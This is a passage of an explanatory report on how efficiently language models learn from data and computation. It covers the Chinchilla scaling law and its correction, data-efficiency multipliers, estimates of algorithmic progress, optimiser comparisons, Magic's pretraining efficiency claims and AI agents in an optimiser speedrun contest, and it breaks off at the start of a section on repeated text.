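# How much more efficiently machines could learn, and what would prove a fundamental barrier

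## What learning efficiency means and how it is measured

Learning efficiency is the amount of skill a machine learning system gains for the data and computation used to train it. It is most often discussed for large language models, programs that learn to write and answer questions by predicting text, because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The computer scientist Albert Gu writes in *More learning, less data* that models train on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), while people learn from orders of magnitude fewer. Some people take this gap as a sign of a fundamental barrier, while others think it shows only that hardly anyone has optimised for learning from little data. Both interpretations rest on measurements that are easy to misread.

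### Training, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training begins, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. The tokeniser from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and many research projects still use it. In each training step, the model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A procedure called the optimiser then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this step over a large body of general text.

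The usual score is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 1 in 7. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training, because a model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it. In *q0*, for instance, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained on 100 million tokens of web text and measured loss on a separate 10 million from the same source. Two losses are comparable only if the tokeniser and the test text are the same.

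No model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary prose, because prose is partly unpredictable. After the words "my neighbour's name is", for example, many names could follow, and nothing in the text determines which one does. The part of the loss that no learner can remove is called irreducible loss.

Everything else depends on the training recipe, the full set of choices behind a training run. These include the architecture (the layout of the function), the objective (what the loss rewards), the optimiser, the order of the data and the number of epochs, or full passes over the data. They also include regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages a model from memorising its data. A common form is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Together these choices give the learner an inductive bias, or prior in Bayesian terms, which is whatever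 it assumes or favours before training on any data. A learner that favours patterns between neighbouring words needs fewer examples when those patterns are the right ones and more when they are not.

### Saving data and saving computation

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. "Data efficiency" means the same thing, and several papers use it as the name of their own measure. Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach that level. Researchers count computation in single arithmetic operations, and training a standard language model takes about 6ND of them, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections afterwards takes four more operations per parameter.

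Data efficiency can rise while compute efficiency falls. One example is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Training five models on the same text takes five times as much computation as training one, but no additional data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that such an ensemble reached a loss for which their standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text.

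Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, made the opposite trade, using more data to save compute. For the first quarter of the training steps, they averaged each group of 16 consecutive tokens into a single input and trained the model to predict the next 16 tokens without regard to order. They then returned to ordinary next-token training. On a model with 10 billion parameters, this took 4,768 GPU-hours and ended at a slightly better loss than the ordinary run (2.236 against 2.252), which took 12,311 GPU-hours, about 2.6 times as many. But the method went through 2 trillion tokens, nearly twice the 1.05 trillion used in the ordinary run.

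The best trade-off between data and computation depends on which is scarcer. With a fixed amount of computation and plenty of fresh text, repeating old text wastes computation. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a single epoch is the best choice per unit of computation, with only minor gains from going up to four. A developer limited mainly by computation will therefore rightly choose a recipe that uses data inefficiently.

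### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute under one training recipe. The best-known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team at DeepMind built to test its predictions:

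L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, fitted the same formula to them and got different constants.

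| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) | Standard error of the corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Two faults explain the difference. The 2022 paper printed rounded values, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which the original team has confirmed. The corrected constants are still quite uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half of B, so the estimate of B is not reliable on its own.

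The correction substantially changes the estimated loss from limited data and the amount of text needed to reduce it. For Chinchilla's own size and data (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), the original and corrected constants give nearly the same total loss, 1.94 and 1.97. However, the original constants attribute 0.16 of the loss to limited data, while the corrected ones attribute only 0.08 and count a larger share as irreducible. Halving the loss from limited data takes about 12 times as much text with the original β and about 6.7 times as much with the corrected one.

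The formula is mainly used to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Minimising loss while holding 6ND constant implies that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants implied about 70, which conflicted with the team's two other methods and with Chinchilla itself; the corrected constants bring the ratio back to 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio stays about the same under three different readings of the original parameter counts, which differ by up to 15.2 per cent. Developers often deliberately use far more tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

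The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a guideline for allocating computation when a model is trained on each token roughly once, not a measure of how much data a model needs. A and B and their exponents depend on that training recipe as much as on language, so a different recipe would have different values.

### The data-efficiency multiplier

Researchers compare recipes on data alone by converting an improvement in loss into an amount of text. The data-efficiency multiplier is how many times as much data a baseline method needs to match a new method's loss. Kim and colleagues write it as D′/D, where D is the data the new method used and D′ is the data the baseline would need.

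Suppose a new method trains on 100 million tokens and reaches a loss of 3.3. The baseline, trained on ever larger samples of the same text, first reaches 3.3 at 500 million tokens. The multiplier is 500/100, or 5.

The baseline's measured points rarely fall exactly on the loss being matched, so the token count usually has to be interpolated. Mandal and colleagues' best system reached a loss of 2.987 on 100 million tokens. Their baseline, Andrej Karpathy's small public training project nanochat, reached 3.0026 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 with 1.4 billion. A straight line between those points crosses 2.987 at 1.287 billion tokens, so the multiplier is 12.9.

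How impressive 12.9 is depends almost entirely on the baseline, nanochat. On the same curve, one ordinary model from the same paper scores about 2.3 after a single pass over the 100 million tokens and about 4 after four passes. The ensemble that the team used as its own comparison scores about 10. The
same trained system that scores 12.9 against nanochat therefore has an advantage of only about 3.2 over the four-pass model and about 1.3 over the ensemble. Kim and colleagues' result also depends on the baseline. Their best recipe, extrapolated to unlimited computation, scores 5.17 against standard practice but only a little over 2 against a version of standard practice with properly tuned regularisation.

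Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, deal with part of this by using a third recipe as a reference. They convert the losses of both methods into equivalent data on the reference curve and report the ratio, which gives the 3.2 and 1.3 above. The ratio still depends as much as before on the method chosen for comparison, but the choice of reference may matter little. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which uses the same procedure, reports that the results stay similar across three candidate reference curves because they have similar exponents and level off at similar losses.

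The multiplier is also sensitive to small changes in loss because the baseline curve is shallow. Nanochat's loss falls by only about 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so near the top of that range a 0.01 improvement in loss adds more than half a point to the multiplier. Mandal and colleagues also calculated the multiplier using average accuracy on three sets of test questions instead of loss. By that measure, the same system's multiplier was 16, and it ranged from 13.2 to 19.9 on the individual tests.

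Estimates of compute efficiency have a similar problem, because the total drop in training cost can be mistaken for improvement in the algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a nanochat model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73, about 600 times less. The post roughly guesses that this reduction comes from four factors multiplied together: 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering for particular machines, and 5 from improvements to the learning algorithm itself.

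### Three quantities that share a name

"Sample efficiency" can refer to how much data a model needs to learn from scratch, how much it needs to learn one more skill after pretraining, or how many examples it needs in a prompt. These amounts differ by many orders of magnitude, and knowing one is little help in estimating the others.

The D in the Chinchilla formula is the amount of data used to train a model from scratch. The parameters start at random values, so everything the trained model can do has to come from the training text or from the inductive bias of the training recipe. Gu's trillions of tokens are also data for training from scratch.

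Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a small specialised dataset, takes far less specialised data than training from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) describes a small model pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python code. A model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed roughly 1,000 times as much Python to reach the same loss. This advantage shrinks as the specialised dataset grows. By the paper's fitted formula, ten times as much Python divides the advantage by between six and seven.

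A small fine-tuning set does not show that a model can learn efficiently from scratch, because pretraining may already have taught it most of what it needs. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains successful fine-tuning on few examples as teaching the model to lay out in explicit steps a reasoning ability it had already gained in pretraining. Skills that pretraining left out are harder to add. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small models on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems in which none of the numbers, including the answer, was zero. The models failed on problems with zero until they had trained on tens or hundreds of examples. Pretraining them first on English text, filtered to remove arithmetic, cut that number by about half. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was pretrained only on error-free solutions to mathematics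 problems and had not learned to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning could add the skill only by running for about as long as pretraining had.

In in-context learning, the user writes a few solved cases followed by a new one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) defines an n-shot prompt as n pairs of input and correct output followed by one more input. For example, three countries with their capitals, followed by a fourth country alone, make a 3-shot prompt. How the model uses the pairs depends heavily on its pretraining. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested translation from rarely written languages into English and found that fine-tuning on the available examples did slightly worse than just placing examples in the prompt. The paper suggests this happened because the models were mostly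 using translation skill they already had, and so few examples could not add much to it.

Comparisons with people can easily mislead if they ignore prior learning. An adult who picks up a board game from one explanation has decades of experience, so the fair comparison is with a pretrained model given the rules in its prompt. A child's first years of language are closer to training from scratch, though researchers disagree about the child's inductive bias.

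### The question

All the measurements above are of recipes that someone has tried. A multiplier of 5 shows that the baseline wasted data, but not how much the new recipe still wastes. A scaling law shows how one recipe improves with more text.

Showing that efficiency gains must stop somewhere takes a different kind of evidence. A lower bound is a proof that every learner in a stated class needs at least a stated amount of data or computation. A fundamental barrier is a limit that holds for every learner in a stated class on a stated task, including learners nobody has built yet. The class matters because better engineering could not overcome a limit on all possible learners, which would be a fact about the task, but other designs could still do better if the limit applied only to networks that learn by small corrections to their parameters. There may also be no limit anywhere near present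 practice. Gu writes that the field has known about the gap with human learning for a while and ignored it because scaling worked so well. That would be consistent with there being many untested improvements, though it doesn't establish that they exist.

Do machines need as much data as they do today because of the problem itself, because of a class of methods, or because of choices nobody has revisited?

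## What research that put scale first did and did not optimise

The view that hardly anyone has optimised for learning from little data rests on an argument about incentives. It has four steps:

1. New text was cheaper than cleverer use of old text.
2. Developers therefore tuned their training recipes to save computation, both in training and in serving the finished model to users.
3. Methods that save data by spending computation therefore looked wasteful, and few people tested them.
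4. The failure of existing models to learn from little data is therefore weak evidence about what is possible.

There is good evidence that developers had these incentives. The conclusion is harder to establish, because people trying to save computation may have explored many of the same methods.

### Why developers used text freely

Repeating text wastes computation when fresh text is plentiful, as it was for years. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) drew on a public collection with 3.8 trillion tokens of web text, more than twice what Chinchilla trained on. Kim and colleagues point out that pretraining researchers have historically treated computation as the limit and assumed an unlimited supply of text.

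The computation needed to serve a model gives developers another reason to train smaller models on more data. By the Chinchilla formula with corrected constants, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion to reach the same loss. Training it would take about 30 per cent more computation, but each token it later read or wrote would take half as much, so it would use less computation overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) treats the general case and finds that the best choice shifts towards smaller models trained for longer as expected use approaches the size of the training set.

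Developers have done this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in August 2025 that training data per active parameter in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total.) Recent models had 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This wastes data, since a larger model could reach the same loss on less text, but it is sensible given the developer's total bill.

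The supply of text cannot keep up with this growth indefinitely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth rates of about 5 times a year for the computation in the largest training runs and 2.5 times a year for datasets. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) gives a similar rate for datasets, 2.4 times a year, based on about 80 language models. Kim and colleagues cite figures in which the stock of web text grows by only about 3 per cent a year, while pretraining computation grows 4 times. Five years at those rates would multiply computation by about 1,000 and add 16 per cent to the stock of web text.

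Even when suitable text became scarce, AI laboratories first responded by buying more. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, notes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories.

Weight decay is one ordinary setting that went unexamined. Many developers set it to 0.1 because OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020, but Kim and colleagues found that the best value for large models trained repeatedly on little text was 30 times higher. Models usually made a single pass over fresh text, which gave them little chance to memorise it, so developers had little reason to test higher values.

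### The two-year error about model size

Even the things that developers tried to optimise could stay badly set for years. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go into a larger model rather than more text. They estimated that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is the amount of computation, and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the budget, a developer following this advice would make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer.

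The advice influenced the design of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text, while Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on only half a token per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended increasing parameters and tokens equally, so that ten times the compute would multiply each by about 3.2. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same amount of compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher and the other large models across a wide range of tests.

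Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found what had gone wrong by rebuilding the 2020 set-up and correcting it one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. In the table, the best model size is proportional to C raised to the exponent shown. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion.

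| Set-up, with each correction added to the last | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

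The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation used by a small model by up to 90 per cent, but by only about 10 per cent for a larger one. Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, and it was so long that small models had to train on more text than they needed just to complete it. The last correction was to choose the learning rate, the amount of text per step and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the learning rate later in training, explained why their results differed from Kaplan's, but it turned out to matter little.

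The error came from bookkeeping and poorly tuned settings, and it went uncorrected for two years even though it affected one of the field's most important decisions. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that it lasted because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

The episode gives the incentives argument useful but limited support. Researchers found the error because a great deal of money depended on the answer, while much less depended on finding the right weight decay for repeated text. But the error was about computation, and correcting it moved developers away from sample efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues had observed that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and their recipe used text sparingly. Chinchilla's recipe used far more text per parameter, and people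 counted it as progress because they measured loss for a given amount of computation.

### How fast the algorithms have improved

If developers neglected sample efficiency, the record of progress should show large savings in computation and few in data. The most widely cited attempt to measure that record is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with one change, replacing N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication Y:

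N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b measure how fast algorithms improve. If b is positive, later models get more from each token. The fit implied that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this rate reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 22,000.

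Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain that large. They also estimate that most of the improvement in performance came from larger models and datasets. Between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, they attribute 6.4 per cent of the improvement to more efficient use of data and 0.8 per cent to more efficient use of parameters. (The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind nearly all current language models.) Taken at face value, those shares would count against the incentives argument, because most of the algorithmic gain was in the use of data.

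However, they can't support that conclusion. The fitted formula cannot distinguish between a model that learns more from the same text and one trained on better text. Anson Ho, the study's first author, later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split between data and parameters, while the estimate for total computation was more stable.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents word order, and measured how much computation each change saved. Most changes reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made a modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an earlier architecture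 that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Scale closed much of the gap. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower level that took more computation to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that the change of architecture gave a gain of 352 times. Correcting Kaplan's ratio to Chinchilla's gave another 3.7 times, and everything else gave about 2.6 times. The product is about 3,360, and 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the change of architecture and the corrected ratio account for 88 per cent of this reconstructed gain.

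The estimate extrapolates from LSTMs with at most 20.5 million parameters to budgets several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that LSTMs might scale better if they were tuned as thoroughly as Transformers have been. This illustrates the incentives argument, because researchers abandoned LSTMs and never gave them the same attention.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress comes from growth in scale. If a developer adopted the Transformer once and then only bought more computers, its models would become more efficient every year compared with LSTMs of the same scale, although the algorithm never changed. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing Transformers of one modern type would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year against LSTMs, and not at all against ordinary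 Transformers.

### Better data or better learners

Another part of the measured progress may not be algorithmic. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), and guessed that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. He then asked whether algorithms could explain so large a fall. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was released in late 2024, nearly six years after GPT-2. A tenfold gain each year would amount to about a millionfold over that period, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

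According to Ho, scale explains part of it and better data probably explains more. Developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text, and then to synthetic text from other models. They also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher, so it overstates the saving.

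Ho credits the case for data to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, where Millidge compares two families of open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger training set that matches the tested skills much more closely. He presents this as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training both old and new recipes on both old and new data, with the same amount of computation.

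Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran a small version of that test, published in September 2026 as Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on the combinations. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. These savings overlap, so the combined reduction is about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

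Patel and Han warn against treating the recipe's share as its full value. Many recipe changes made very large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down, and a small experiment cannot show this. Careful data filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too.

The published yearly rates differ so widely partly because they measure different things.

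| Estimate | What it covers | Computation saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining against an LSTM, 2012–2023, without better data | About 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, one researcher's best guess in 2026 | About 10 times |

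The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. The estimate tracks how quickly later models match a capability already reached, so it includes gains from distillation and post-training.

Byrnes would count much less of this as progress in learning. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he separates changes to the learning algorithm from better data, engineering for particular machines, and methods that let a model handle longer texts. He estimates that the gain from changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 is probably less than 10 times, excluding the Transformer itself and the choice of good settings for it. Engineering gains can be large, but they are limited because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.

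His distinction matters even more for sample efficiency. Someone who selects the most useful tenth of the web can train on a tenth of the text, but the learner gets no more from each page than before. A large gain from better data therefore shows that much of the old text was of little use. It doesn't show that anyone has improved the learner, or that the learner is hard to improve.

Byrnes draws a lesson that goes against the incentives argument. He describes two views of machine learning. In one, people who try to do something soon come close to the best that the available data and hardware allow, unless they switch to a fundamentally different approach. In the other, thousands of person-years of work would uncover many improvements that together are worth orders of magnitude. He thinks the history of language models favours the first view, though only weakly. If he is right, that history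 shows that people came close to the limit of what they were trying to do, which was to save computation with a Transformer and plenty of text.

### Magic's fifty-fold saving

A September 2026 result suggests that even computation was far from fully optimised. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe used about 48 times less computation to match the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, on private code. The company estimates that a training run at that level costs about $0.5 million.

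Magic made the measurements itself. It scored models by their loss per byte of text, which allows comparison between models with different tokenisers, and fitted a curve to its own models to find how much computation they needed to match each competitor. The code came from Magic's own repositories and from others it had acquired from start-ups. Magic removed test documents that closely resembled its training data. It could not do the same for its competitors, but any overlap with their training data would have favoured them.

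The savings varied greatly with the kind of text and the competitor:

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 29 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 24 | 41 | 35 |
| Worked answers to mathematics problems | 127 | 72 | 58 | 15 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 62 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 26 | 49 | 38 |
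| Physics papers | 29 | 16 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 12 | 16 | 22 |

Among research papers, the saving was largest in computer science, which is close to Magic's goal of automating AI research. That fits with careful selection of training data, which Magic lists as a source of its gain, along with changes to the architecture, the optimiser and the training objective. Magic describes the total gain as the product of tens of changes. No single breakthrough is necessary, because thirty changes that each raised efficiency by 14 per cent would together raise it about 50-fold.

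Magic's method for selecting those changes may help explain why other developers might have missed them. For each candidate change, it trained three models spanning a hundredfold range of computation and kept the change only if the trend suggested a benefit at large scale. Many tricks that improved tiny models did not help big ones. Some features found in most language models were unnecessary.

Part of Magic's 48-fold saving may come from a different choice about serving costs. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and has about 49 billion active parameters, which is about 675 tokens per active parameter. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training at that ratio takes about three times as much computation as the most efficient ratio would to reach the same loss. This estimate is rough because the formula describes models that use all their parameters for every token. Magic has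 not published its parameter and token counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its saving comes from a different ratio of tokens to parameters.

For the same reason, the result does not measure sample efficiency. Magic probably used much less text, because a budget 48 times smaller than DeepSeek's could train a model with only about one billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. But it is unknown how much less text Magic used, or how much of the benefit came from choosing better text.

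Models with similar loss also differed in skill after further training. Magic gave its models brief reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The model that roughly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on loss then solved 31 per cent of a private set of competition problems. DeepSeek's finished model, which had presumably received far more of this training, solved 65 per cent. A Magic model with ten times the pretraining computation solved 72 per cent.

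The comparison covers only models whose weights are public. Magic estimates that two newer models from other companies, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would explain part of Magic's lead over that model. Even so, a small team cut the quantity that well-funded laboratories were trying to reduce to less than a tenth of what those laboratories' 2026 recipes needed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people quickly get close to the limit, unless most of the gain came from data.

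### A decade of work on optimisers

The search for better optimisers is the strongest historical evidence against large hidden gains. For about a decade, researchers have proposed replacements for Adam, the standard optimiser since the mid-2010s, and its variant AdamW, often claiming that the replacements train models up to twice as fast.

Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning every optimiser separately. They mainly compared how many tokens each optimiser needed to reach a given loss, so their results measure data efficiency when training on fresh text. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. The best were about 1.3 times as efficient on small models and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the advantage claimed for the alternatives had come from comparing them with poorly tuned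 baselines. Changing only the learning rate in GPT-3's widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

Muon is the most successful new optimiser. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, based on its recent corrections, whereas Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together and evens out the correction so that a few directions do not dominate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified version, which holds the overall size of each table fixed, keeps a 20 to 30 per cent advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that this advantage grows with longer training.

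Ten years of work by many people therefore reduced the text needed by perhaps a quarter. This is evidence against expecting a tenfold gain from every neglected part of a training recipe. It is weaker evidence about sample efficiency as a whole, because nearly all of these comparisons used a single pass over plentiful text. An optimiser that is only slightly better in that setting could be much better, or worse, when the model sees the same text sixteen times.

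*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026) shows how the usual measures can hide a saving in data. The benchmark compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon did better in every main comparison when both had equal data, but AdamW did better on language when both had equal training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. The slowdown is partly due to how Muon was programmed, since Wen and colleagues cite work that reduces the extra computation to under 10 per cent.

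### AI agents on a small training run

If a shortage of people to try things has held back better recipes, AI systems that run experiments themselves could help find them. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI systems, tested this with a public contest to improve the optimiser of a small language model. The contest fixes the model and the data, and scores entries by the number of training steps needed to reach a target loss.

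Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by agents built on 18 AI models, working without human help. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours and got down to 2,726 in a run of 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the starting recipe and the best human entry. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps, and several of the weaker models barely improved on the starting recipe. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of Fable, so these results are not the limit of what agents can do.

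If every step uses the same amount of text, taking fewer steps also saves data: 17 per cent for the best agent and 21 per cent for the best human entry. These savings are similar to the modest gains from other work on optimisers. The agents were quick and persistent in a contest where people had already shown that improvement was possible, but none passed the human record. The contest also rewards the kind of small-scale trick that, in Magic's experience, often fails on larger models. It doesn't show what agents would find if the score were loss on a fixed small dataset and computation were unlimited.

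### What laboratories may already know

The published record leaves out most of the work at the largest companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to save computation. Most make training about 1.2 times as efficient, some about 2 times and a very few about 10 times. He guessed that together they raise efficiency about 4 times a year. Byrnes, who quotes the passage in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that some of this is double counting. When a company buys more chips, its software may at first use them less fully. Restoring the old level could then count as an algorithmic gain, even though it only makes the new hardware as useful as the old.

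If laboratories already have unpublished recipes that need much less text, the published methods are further from the limit than they appear, so such successes would not support the idea of a barrier. Unpublished failures are a more serious problem for the incentives argument. A laboratory that had spent two years and a large budget on learning from little data, and found nothing, would have good evidence that the problem is hard and little reason to tell anyone.

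Such efforts have become more likely because the incentives have changed. Members of the OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5 said in 2025 that computation was no longer the main constraint on their best models, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5*. Investors have also begun to fund these efforts. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computation, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It has no product yet, so the funding is evidence of investors' interest but not of the laboratory's ability.

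In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. While text was plentiful, little improvement was to be expected whether or not a barrier existed. Now that some developers are short of data and have computation to spare, continued failure to improve would begin to count as evidence that the problem is hard.

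## What happens when language models are trained for limited data

Since 2023, several research groups have fixed the amount of text, allowed far more computation than usual, and looked for the training recipe with the lowest loss. These experiments are the most direct test of whether ordinary recipes waste data. On small collections of text, the best new recipes perform as well as a conventional recipe given roughly four to thirteen times as much text.

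### How much repeated text is worth

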